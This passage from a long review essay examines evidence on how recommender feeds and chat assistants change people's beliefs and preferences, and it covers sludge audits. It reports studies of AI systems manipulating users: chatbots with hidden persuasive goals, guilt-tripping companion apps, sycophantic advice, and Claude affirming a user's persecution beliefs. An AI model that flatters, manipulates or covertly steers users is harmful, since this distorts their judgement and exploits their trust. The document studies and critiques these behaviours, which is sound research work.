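Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, looked for such a gap on Twitter (now X). In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also fetched the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw the tweets in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

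Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than those from a chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small.) But they rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 lower. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47, and more hostility towards the other party, by 0.24. After reading them, people felt worse about that party. Yet Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with a chronological one.

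So the algorithm kept people longer with political posts that they valued less. Their behaviour and stated preferences differed at one moment, but the audit didn't measure whether anyone's preferences had changed. Participants also judged twenty tweets one by one, which is unlike scrolling, and they were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. The algorithm's small overall advantage counts against any claim that engagement ranking generally shows people what they don't want.

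### How much use is unwanted

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) estimated how much of their app use people would rather avoid. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and recorded the participants' phone time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They gave a randomly chosen group a tool for setting daily limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the user couldn't override it immediately.

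Nobody paid participants to set limits on their own use, but 78% set limits that constrained them and kept those limits through the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the limit-setting tool for three weeks. People content with their future choices would have no reason to pay to block them.

In a second treatment, the researchers paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, these participants still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. Allcott and colleagues take this as evidence of habit, because using the apps less at one time made people use them less later.

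They then combined the two results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 48 minutes of use a day, or 31% of the total. This is higher than the 22 minutes measured in the experiment because the model includes the way each lapse strengthens a habit, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade.

The excess varied widely between people. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) put it at under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how long they spent on their phones. They also point out that people can overuse a product and still benefit greatly from it.

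The participants were volunteers, the pandemic had just begun, and short-form video has grown enormously since. The surveys also guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, which probably made the tool more effective. The experiment measured time on whole apps, including messages from friends, so the results don't show how much of the unwanted time came from recommender systems' ranking.

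Screen time measures behaviour, and the demand for limits is evidence of what people want their later selves to do. The lower use after the payments stopped comes closest to a preference change, because it outlasted the payments. But a habit can weaken without any change in a person's view of social media, and money caused this drop, rather than a feed.

### Switching the algorithm off in 2020

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta ran large experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In the best known, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) recounts that people used the platforms less and saw a substantially different mix of political content. But up to three months after the experiment began, the researchers detected no effect on polarization or political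 attitudes.

Other teams on the project reduced reshared posts, removed political advertisements, or showed people fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. They found no effect on polarization either. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, notes that the last of these experiments didn't produce the predicted fall in polarized or extremist attitudes.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that a ranking algorithm sustains people's political views from week to week. They are weaker evidence about how those views formed, because the participants had already been using ranked feeds. If a feed had changed someone's views in 2017, switching it off in 2020 might not have changed them back.

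### Switching it on, and re-ranking it

Gauthier and colleagues could test the effects of switching feeds in both directions because, in the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The researchers paid people to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey.

About a quarter of them had been using the chronological feed. Those in this group who switched to the algorithm became more engaged, by 0.14 standard deviations, and their opinions became more conservative. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's President Zelensky favourably. Among the people who started on the algorithm,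 switching it off changed none of these opinions. Party allegiance and hostility towards the other party didn't change in either group. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that such identities may take much longer to change than opinions on current issues.

The researchers found a likely reason for the one-way effect. People who switched to the algorithm began following more conservative activists, and people who switched away from it kept following the same accounts. A user who turns the algorithm off therefore still sees much of what it introduced her to. This could also help explain the null results from 2020.

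This account has two weaknesses. The researchers didn't switch the algorithmic feed on and then off again for the same people, so the evidence that the effect persists comes from comparing two different groups. Those groups were also self-selected, because people on the chronological feed had actively chosen it. They were older and more often college-educated. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such traits, but they say that unmeasured differences, such as a desire for control, could still contribute to it.

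Of the outcomes the experiment measured, following an account is behaviour, a view of the Trump investigations is largely a belief, and the ranking of policy issues is closer to a preference. These opinions may last only because users still see activists' posts, which are part of the setting that produced them. A strict test of whether the opinions last without those posts would remove the newly followed accounts and ask users again.

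Two other experiments left the platforms' algorithms running and changed the order or content of what people saw. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) studied 1,256 X users for ten days in the summer of 2024. A language model identified posts that expressed attitudes such as contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic practices. After three days of observation, a browser extension moved these posts down some users' feeds and added more of them to other users' feeds.

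People's feelings towards the other party warmed by 2.1 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100 when they saw fewer hostile posts, and cooled by 2.5 when they saw more. Each shift is about as large as the change in Americans' average feelings over three years or slightly more. Anger and sadness also rose and fell with the number of hostile posts, but only while people were scrolling, and there was no effect on emotions in the final survey. Time on X, reposts and likes didn't change significantly. People took the final survey within a day or so of the end of the experiment, too soon to show whether the warmer feelings lasted.

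Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer and larger test, with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 election. They compared the default feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit with five alternatives. One ranked posts that showed compassion or reasoning higher and insults lower, while another added news from trustworthy sources. Across all five, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees. An overall index of polarization fell by only 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

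Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by about 19 on X. The feeds reduced hostility, but people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The effects might be larger if a platform changed everybody's feed, since the extension worked only on desktop computers and couldn't alter what other people posted. But the last survey took place while the new rankings were still running, so, like the ten-day study, it couldn't show whether the effects on attitudes would last once the feeds returned to normal.

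### The case that feeds reflect existing tastes

There is a good case that recommender systems mostly give people more of what they already liked. Milli and colleagues review studies which found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through their own subscriptions or through links on other websites. Critics had earlier argued that YouTube's recommendations led viewers down "rabbit holes" to extreme videos. Research on Google's search engine has found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which a system shows people only content that matches their views.

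Careless clicking doesn't fully explain people's partisan taste, which also shows in their considered answers. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets by what users said they wanted, anger declined, but so did the number of posts from the other party, and hostility towards that party stayed about the same. The shift in opinion on X seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved, although the sample was too small to be sure. That pattern fits a feed that strengthens people's existing leanings.

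Some of this evidence relies on the assumption that a person's subscriptions reflect her own taste. The X experiment makes that doubtful, because if an algorithm affects whom she follows, her subscriptions are partly a result of the algorithm. The view that feeds reflect existing tastes therefore describes what people ordinarily see better than it explains how they came to want it. None of these experiments shows a feed creating a taste from nothing, but the X experiment suggests that a feed can shift opinions slightly and that the new subscriptions may help sustain the shift.

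### Why lasting change is hard to prove

Suppose that over a year the woman's video app shows her more and more cooking programmes, and she watches more of them. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out that this pattern has several possible explanations. The system may have discovered a taste she always had. Her taste may have changed, with or without the system's help. Or the system may have trained her to behave in ways that score well.

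A comparison group unaffected by recommender systems would separate some of these explanations, but one is hard to find. Most potential participants have used ranked feeds for years, and people who choose to avoid them probably differ in other ways. People also influence one another, so changing one person's feed can affect her friends, as *Opinion dynamics* stresses. Even a chronological feed contains posts by people who have learned what ranking algorithms promote.

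Most of these trials also lasted only weeks or months, while a taste may take years to form, and platforms can alter their algorithms midway without telling anyone. Results also depend on when a trial runs. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a simulation study, found that moving to a chronological feed raised engagement in about a third of the months it examined, although the X experiment had suggested a fall. A seven-week trial could easily fall in an unusual period.

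A decisive study would recruit people who were new to a platform and record their preferences before they saw a feed. It would randomly assign whole groups of friends to different rankings, so that researchers could measure influence within each group, and keep each group on its assigned ranking for a year or more. The researchers would need a measure of preference other than clicks, such as choices people make in advance, with time to reflect. They would also need to give everyone the same facts about the options, to rule out changes in belief as an explanation for the results.

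Then they would withdraw the rankings, unfollow the accounts people had followed because of them, and give everyone the same choices several months later. They would also ask participants whether they welcomed any change and the way it came about. The sample would have to be very large, because the six-month experiment needed more than 9,000 people to detect an effect of 0.03 standard deviations, and thousands dropped out before its last survey. Only a platform could easily run such a trial, but outsiders would have reason to trust the result only if independent researchers controlled the design and data.

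## How far do chat assistants change what people believe and want?

The effects of chat assistants are easier to test than those of feeds. A researcher can ask people what they think about an issue, have some of them discuss it with a language model while others chat about an unrelated topic, and then ask everyone again. Many experiments now use this design, and they provide strong evidence that ten minutes of conversation can change what people say they believe. It is much less clear whether it can change what they want, partly because few researchers have gone back later to ask.

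### Political opinions and the pull of facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports what are probably the largest experiments on this question, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with one of 19 language models, and rated the statement again. The researchers had told the model which side to argue for. The average conversation lasted nine minutes, and the average version of the chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points compared with a control group.

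The team varied many features of the chatbot to see what made it persuasive. Larger models were slightly more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training. Companies' later training mattered more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The team also trained a separate model on about 56,000 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, level with a much larger commercial one.

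The chatbot's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. A chatbot told to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well than simply telling the chatbot to be persuasive, as did deep canvassing, a sympathetic listening technique that campaigners use on doorsteps. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average and never more than one.

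Across all the conversations, 81% of the checkable claims were accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since telling one model to make things up produced more false claims but no detectable gain in persuasion. More likely, a model pushed to make a great many claims runs short of accurate ones.

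This makes the influence hard to classify. Rational persuasion needs evidence that the listener can assess, but under the facts instruction that version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. In a chat of average length, that is about one every twenty seconds, too many for anyone to check more than a few. The method of drafting twelve replies also looks careless in Klenk's sense, because it selects whichever reply is expected to persuade, whether or not it shows the listener a good reason. On the other hand, people accept unchecked facts from teachers and newspapers every day, and most of the chatbots' claims were true.

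A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Agreeing with a policy partly means judging it to be good, so this is some evidence that people's preferences changed. But a woman who now supports a policy because a chatbot told her it would shorten hospital waiting lists may want the same things as before and have a new belief about how to get them.

### Chatbots against debaters and fundraisers

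*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well chatbots and people persuade others by text. The people included random members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 people, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

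| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them. They could also open their old transcripts and see what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims per conversation, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual on the human side had a higher estimated persuasiveness than the AI. Of the participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with between 24% and 34% for the human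 groups.

The AI's lead came from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made the AI write about 51 words and wait as long as a debater would, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This fits the earlier finding about facts, but it limits the result to typed conversation, because a debater speaking aloud would say more than 200 words in 95 seconds.

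In the last experiment, the AI competed with 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm to raise money for Save the Children. It was more than three times as effective as the canvassers at getting people to donate real money. But a donation is a choice, and one gift doesn't show that the donor cares more about children than before.

### Conspiracy theories

Chat assistants can also correct false beliefs. In experiments that Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in 2024, people described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained what had convinced them. A language model then argued against the theory, responding to the reasons they had given. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), belief fell by 16.5 points among 2,190 participants after three rounds of conversation, and the effect was still there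 two months later. Many psychologists had assumed that counterevidence could hardly change such beliefs, because they thought people held them for reasons other than accuracy.

To find out why the dialogues worked, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two more experiments with 2,193 Americans, reported in *Just the Facts*, and removed one possible cause at a time. In one version, they told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. In another, they presented the conversation as a debate, which should have put people on their guard. In others, they had the AI inform people rather than persuade them, or cut its replies to about half the length. The effect persisted in all these versions. It shrank substantially only when the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or argument, even though the AI still told people that the theory was false.

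A single message written for the individual believer also worked about as well as a dialogue. That seems to contradict Hackenburg's 2025 experiments, in which a conversation was between 41% and 52% more persuasive than a written message. The results probably differ because Costello's message replied to the reasons the believer had just given, while Hackenburg's made a general 200-word case for a policy. Conversation may matter mainly because it reveals what a person needs to hear about.

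These dialogues are the best example of rational persuasion by a machine. They persuaded people by giving reasons, and they worked on people who knew what the AI was trying to do, so the influence did not depend on concealment. Whether it benefits people does depend on the AI being right. Hackenburg and colleagues cite another experiment in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, and according to Bengio and colleagues, researchers don't yet know whether models are equally good at producing true and false beliefs. Someone who reasons well when she changes her mind in response to good evidence may reason the same way about evidence a chatbot has invented.

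### Manipulative wording and whether it works

So far the chatbots have mostly used arguments. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied what happens when a chatbot uses guilt, fear or false urgency. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The topics were public policy, investments and food supplements.

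A third of the participants read a set of cards that favoured one side. The others talked to an AI with a hidden goal of pushing them towards one option. For one AI group, the researchers told the AI to use manipulative cues from a list of eight. For the other, they gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. Afterwards participants could act on their views, such as by signing a petition or staking part of a bonus payment on their investment plan. They thought these actions were real until the end, when they learned otherwise.

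The researchers measured how often the AI used manipulative cues separately from how often people changed. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the AI's replies contained at least one cue when it was instructed to manipulate. When it had only the hidden goal, 8.8% of its replies still did. Another language model counted the cues, after the team had checked its judgements against human ones.

The manipulative version gave more than three times as many manipulative replies as the other version but had little extra influence. On policy, people who used either version changed their views and signed petitions more than those who read the cards, with no significant difference between the two versions. On investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening views that people already leaned towards, but no better at making them switch sides or stake their bonus. It made more people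 switch sides only on health. On that topic, the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening views, perhaps because the model's safety training made it repetitive on medical subjects.

People were less likely to move towards the AI's position in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to when it spoke ill of other groups or made them doubt their surroundings. These correlations are weak, and the cause could run the other way, since a chatbot may appeal to guilt because it is failing to persuade.

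The experiment provides less evidence about the effect of concealment, because both versions of the AI had a hidden goal. It also doesn't show that the cues are harmless. On the Kantian accounts, a guilt trip that fails is still an attempt to use someone's feelings to steer them, and Akbulut and colleagues count it as a harm of process whatever the outcome.

Tests without human participants can mislead about how far assistants change people's minds. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) had 13 language models give advice in 1,000 invented situations, with another model playing the user and a third scoring the advice for 15 manipulative tactics. Flattering feedback was among the most common tactics, and flat denial of facts never appeared. The more manipulative the adviser, the less the simulated user resisted, with a correlation of about −0.89. Real people in the DeepMind experiment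 didn't show such a simple pattern. The benchmark is useful for comparing what models write. Four of the five highest-ranked models for general ability had the worst manipulation scores, but the fifth, GPT-5.4, did not, so a highly capable model isn't necessarily highly manipulative.

### Advice with a hidden purpose

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) describes PUPPET, a project in which 1,035 British and American participants each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or whether to trust companies with their data. They rated a related belief, discussed the question with GPT-4o for five to ten rounds, and rated the belief again.

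Some participants talked to a chatbot with a hidden incentive that went against their interests. For example, a person asking about investing might get a chatbot meant to make her invest more money, even at high risk. Other participants got a chatbot with a hidden but well-meant incentive, or with no hidden incentive. Participants whose chatbot had a harmful incentive had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief.

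The paper also reports that beliefs moved by an average of 15.7 points, but this figure counts movement in either direction and includes people whose adviser had no hidden purpose, so it doesn't measure the effect of manipulation. The typical participant's beliefs hardly moved. The chatbots with hidden incentives were also instructed to use manipulative tactics, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the incentives from that of the tactics. An earlier experiment by Sahand Sabour and others, which Shen and colleagues cite, found that a covert incentive alone was nearly as effective as one combined with explicit psychological tactics. Together with the DeepMind results, this suggests that the adviser's aim matters more than its tone.

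Reading transcripts for manipulative phrases may be a poor way to find out who has been influenced. Shen and colleagues applied several existing methods for detecting manipulation to their conversations. Only a general rating of persuasiveness was related to how far people's beliefs had moved, and that relation was weak. Human readers also had trouble judging manipulation consistently. Two trained annotators scored 17 conversations on a five-point scale and gave the same score to about a third of them.

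No one in this experiment answered questions again after the day they took part. In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) followed people for a week and reported that the effects of manipulative wording lasted, especially when it appealed to authority. But they had only 120 participants and measured persistence with their own index, based on a model of how diseases spread. A larger study with plainer measures is needed to settle whether the effects last.

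### Companions that resist a goodbye

Many companion chatbots on the market behave like the one that told the woman it would be lonely. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) looked at 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. The apps answered about two in five with an emotional tactic. Some replies made users feel guilty for leaving, others hinted at something they would miss, and a few described the character physically holding them back.

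The team then tested these replies on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. People who got a manipulative reply to their goodbye went on to engage with the chatbot up to 14 times as much as those who got an ordinary one. They stayed out of curiosity, or because they were angry and wanted to object, not because they were enjoying themselves more. Many also said they felt manipulated and were more inclined to give up the app, particularly when the reply had been needy or controlling.

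The replies clearly changed people's choices. For a few minutes, people didn't do what they had just said they would do, and some resented it. The experiment doesn't show that the replies made anyone fonder of the chatbot, and the anger suggests that some replies had the opposite effect.

Attachment grows over weeks or months, so a single chat can't reproduce it. Tens of millions of people use companion apps, and Bengio and colleagues cite several studies in which products built for engagement, including some of these apps, fostered psychological dependence. They also mention users who developed delusions or took their own lives after long exchanges with chatbots, though investigations of those cases were still under way. Cases like these show that serious harm can occur alongside heavy use, but not how often the chatbot caused it, because lonely or unwell people may be more likely to seek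 one out.

### Advice that flatters

An assistant can also influence people by agreeing with them. Myra Cheng and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared 11 language models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

In two experiments with 1,604 people, the researchers then compared flattering advice with advice that was more willing to disagree. In one experiment, participants talked to an AI about a quarrel from their own lives. Those who got the flattering version ended up more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

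The first effect is a change in what people believed about who was at fault, and the second is a change in what they intended to do. Some participants may have wanted reconciliation less, while others may have wanted it just as much but decided that the other person should make the first move. Participants' readiness to use the assistant again is a small sign of attachment. It is also awkward for companies, because ratings from satisfied users would favour the version that left them in a worse position to mend the quarrel.

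Flattery is harder to notice than a guilt trip. The woman with the eleven o'clock rule can recognize a plea. But if she asks whether it was reasonable to snap at her sister for ringing during the finale, and the assistant tells her she was setting a healthy boundary, she may simply feel understood.

### Writing with a biased assistant

In all these experiments, people were talking to something, whereas a writing assistant suggests words that users then put their names to. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant set up to favour one answer.

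A biased AI writing assistant affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Bengio and colleagues report that the experiment had 1,506 participants, involved about five minutes of writing and found a shift of 13 points, and that fewer than 30% of participants noticed the bias. The researchers call writing with AI suggestions an understudied form of influence.

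The shift has at least two possible explanations. People may have found the suggestions convincing as arguments. Or they may have accepted a sentence to save time, read it back under their own name and concluded that they believed it. The second explanation resembles Franklin and colleagues' claim that behaviour can shape preferences as well as express them. It would also be more troubling, because the writer would have no argument to examine or speaker to distrust.

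### The experiments by effect and means

The table sorts the experiments by what changed and by the main means of influence. Several used more than one.

| What changed | Main means | Experiment | Result | Last measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Reasons | Costello, Pennycook and Rand's dialogues of 2024 | 16.5 points less belief in a conspiracy theory | Two months later |
| Belief, perhaps preference | Reasons, many of them uncheckable at the time | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 9.4 points on political issues | One month later, when 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained |
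| Belief | Concealment and pressure | Shen and colleagues | Odds of moving towards a harmful belief doubled | Same session |
| Belief | Concealment | Jakesch and colleagues | 13 points after writing with a biased assistant | Same session |
| Belief and intention | Flattery | Cheng and colleagues | Surer of being right, less willing to make amends | Same session |
| Belief and choice | Concealment, with or without pressure | Akbulut and colleagues | More changed views, petitions and investments than with cards, but not on every topic | Same session |
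| Choice | Open appeals for money | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | More than three times as effective as canvassers | At the time of the gift |
| Choice | Pressure | De Freitas and colleagues | Up to 14 times as much engagement after a goodbye | Same session |
| Attachment | Flattery | Cheng and colleagues | Readier to use the assistant again | Same session |

No row in the table lists preference alone. The effects tracked for longest came from giving people reasons, but that may only reflect which effects researchers chose to track. The experiments on flattery and concealment ended the day they began, so nobody knows whether their effects fade faster than the effects of reasons.

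### From the laboratory to daily use

Chat assistants probably have weaker effects in ordinary life than in experiments, where participants are paid for their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it is unclear how many people would sit through a long political discussion with a machine outside an experiment. Participants in their experiments stayed for seven rounds on average when they could have left after two, but they had already set the time aside. People in daily life also hear from friends, newspapers and rival campaigns, and have more to lose by being wrong.

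Bengio and colleagues find little systematic evidence that real-world AI manipulation is widespread or more effective than human manipulation. When AI companies investigated influence campaigns that had used their systems, they found few signs that people had shared the material widely. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was AI-generated. Getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it, and cheaper writing doesn't lower the cost of distribution.

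These figures mostly concern public campaigns, however, and we can infer almost nothing from them about a private conversation in which someone asks whether to leave her husband. An assistant that people already consult doesn't have to find an audience, and laboratory studies may in some ways underestimate its influence. Participants used an unfamiliar chatbot once, whereas regular users return to an assistant they trust. According to Bengio and colleagues, recent research suggests that longer and more personal interactions make people more likely to find an assistant persuasive. Researchers also cannot ethically test the worst cases. Shen and colleagues deliberately kept to low-stakes questions, and warn that their results may understate what happens when more is at risk.

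Records of real conversations fill part of this gap. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026), a study from Claude's developer, Anthropic, used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude. It looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort a person's view of reality, lead them to value judgements that aren't really theirs, or get them to act against their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common when people discussed relationships or how to live.

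In some of these conversations, Claude enthusiastically confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting him. In others, it judged a user's partner from the user's account alone, or wrote an entire personal message that the user seemed to send word for word. A rate below one in a thousand is low for any one user, but a service with ten million conversations a day could still produce thousands of severe cases in that time.

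The study measures risk, and the researchers could seldom see what people did next or whether their values had changed. Someone who sends a message that Claude wrote may be saying what she already wanted to say. The study also cannot show how the same people would have fared with a friend's advice or with no advice. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential, as Cheng's participants had done with flattering advice. Users gave these ratings at the time, before they had experienced the results.

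## When does friction become sludge, and what does AI do to it?

A company can keep a customer without changing her mind by making it so tedious to leave that she puts it off. Suppose the woman with the eleven o'clock rule decides to cancel her video subscription, which took her one minute to sign up for. Cancelling takes twelve minutes, and she gives up halfway.

### Intent, excess and harmful nudges

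If the company hid the cancellation page on purpose, everyone who uses the word would call this sludge. If the page is merely old and badly organised, Thaler's definition seems to exclude it, because he requires bad intentions. Sunstein's definition includes it, because it covers any excessive friction, though he considers deliberate sludge morally worse.

Sunstein's version is closer to what troubles people, which includes friction that is rarely deliberate, such as broken links. *Vulnerability to and acceptability of different types of sludge* reports a 2025 survey of 1,591 people in Ireland, who felt particularly vulnerable to outdated websites with broken links, unfriendly staff, documents full of jargon and sites that are hard to navigate.

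The choice of definition also affects what a designer has to do. A team can clear itself under Thaler's definition by showing that it meant no harm, while Sunstein's requires it to find out how long people take and how many give up. Outsiders can time a cancellation, but they can rarely see a motive, and there may be none if a program tests many cancellation pages and keeps the one that loses the fewest subscribers.

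The difficulty with Sunstein's definition is the word "excessive". Frolov (2026), in *Sludge, transaction benefits, and cognitive institutions*, describes sludge as friction that people subjectively experience as excessive. One person may complete a form in ten seconds, while another may be unable to complete it. Atzori (2025), in *Measuring Administrative Friction*, criticizes existing definitions and measurement methods as vague.

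Writers also disagree about whether designs that make a harmful choice too easy count as sludge. *What is sludge?* (Newall, 2022) gives an example from online gambling, where sites let customers cap their own deposits. Some sites offered a drop-down list with limits of up to £100,000 a month. When the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began inside the British government, replaced the list with a blank box, the average limit fell by 40%. The list didn't obstruct anyone, but it steered people towards higher limits, which protected them less.

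Newall would call this sludge, which he wants to define as any influence that leaves people worse off as judged by themselves. Thaler's 2018 editorial gives this definition some support, since it offered Bernie Madoff's investment fraud as an example of sludge. Shahab and Lades (2021), in *Sludge and transaction costs*, reserve the term for excessive friction that hinders beneficial actions. Stuart Mills, a behavioural economist, defines sludge without reference to harm. He argues that any nudge towards one option adds friction to the others, so a supermarket that puts fruit at the front creates sludge for crisps. He then needs extra terms to say whether an influence helps or hurts.

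The narrower usage is more helpful to a designer because the two faults need different fixes. Removing steps fixes sludge, but it doesn't fix autoplay that starts the next episode in five seconds. Autoplay already has too few steps, so the designer has to change the default. A team that calls both faults sludge may look for screens to remove, find none, and conclude that its product is fine.

### How a sludge audit works

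A sludge audit is a way to decide whether friction is excessive. Sunstein proposed the idea, and the government of New South Wales in Australia made it a routine procedure. The NSW Behavioural Insights Unit explains in *Making government easier by eliminating ‘sludge’* (2021) that officials work out how long each step takes and what that time costs, then rate customers' experience of each step.

To audit the video subscription, an auditor would list every step a person must take to cancel, time each one, count how many people stop at each one, and ask what it protects. In an example with invented figures, 1,000 subscribers set out to cancel in one month. A week later, the auditor asks everyone who stopped partway whether they still want to cancel.

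| Step | Minutes | People who stopped here | Of these, still want to cancel | What the step protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cancellation page | 3 | 150 | 140 | Nothing |
| Enter the password again | 1 | 20 | 15 | The account, from strangers |
| Fill in a questionnaire | 2 | 60 | 55 | The company's market research |
| Decline three special offers | 2 | 100 | 40 | People who would stay at a lower price |
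| Wait for an agent in a chat window | 3.5 | 160 | 150 | Nothing |
| Confirm | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | People who clicked by mistake |
| Total | 12 | 500 | 400 | |

Of the 1,000 people who set out to cancel, 500 don't finish, and 400 of those still want to cancel. At £10 a month each, those 400 pay a total of £4,000 for every month they stay.

The follow-up question matters because people may also stop because they have changed their minds. The offers and the questionnaire take equally long, but most people who stopped at the offers were content to stay, while almost no one who stopped at the questionnaire was. One offer beside the cancel button would probably serve those who are content to stay without making everyone else refuse three offers.

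The confirmation screen is harder to judge. It takes 510 people half a minute each, more than four hours in total, to save ten from a mistake. That is worth it if cancelling wipes a list of films that someone has built up over years, but not if those ten could rejoin in a minute.

Cancelling might take two minutes if the link were on the account page and the steps were a password, one offer and a confirmation. That is still twice as long as signing up, but the extra minute protects her account. So a ratio of twelve to one is a reason to look closely at a process, but whether the process is sludge depends on what each step is for.

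Mills, Whittle and colleagues (2023), in *Dark patterns and sludge audits*, used a quicker method, counting the clicks needed to open and delete an account on 14 online services. In the first audit, in late 2022, eight were harder to leave than to join. Spotify took 4 clicks to join and 19 to leave. When a second auditor repeated the exercise about seven months later, Spotify took 3 clicks to join and 9 to leave. Facebook still took 5 to join, but the clicks needed to leave had risen from 9 to 24. Two careful people can evidently have quite different experiences of the same kind of process. Both auditors got stuck going round in circles and had to experiment or search the web for a way out.

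Click counts can also miss pressure on users. Amazon Prime took 4 clicks to join and only 6 to leave, but Mills and colleagues found that the cancellation pages stressed what the customer would lose and repeatedly offered chances to turn back. As outsiders, the researchers couldn't see how many people gave up trying to cancel. Only Amazon has that figure, which is one argument for the proposal by Albert, Sax and Helberger, in *Digital Fairness Act*, that traders should have to show their designs don't exploit users.

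Public bodies have had good results from sludge audits. The New South Wales planning department cut the time customers spent ordering its free trees by 73% by removing sludge from the process, which the NSW Behavioural Insights Unit valued at A$213 an order. The department wanted people to finish their orders, but a subscription company earns money when customers don't finish cancelling, and it could use the same audit to find its most profitable steps.

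### What dark patterns do to choices

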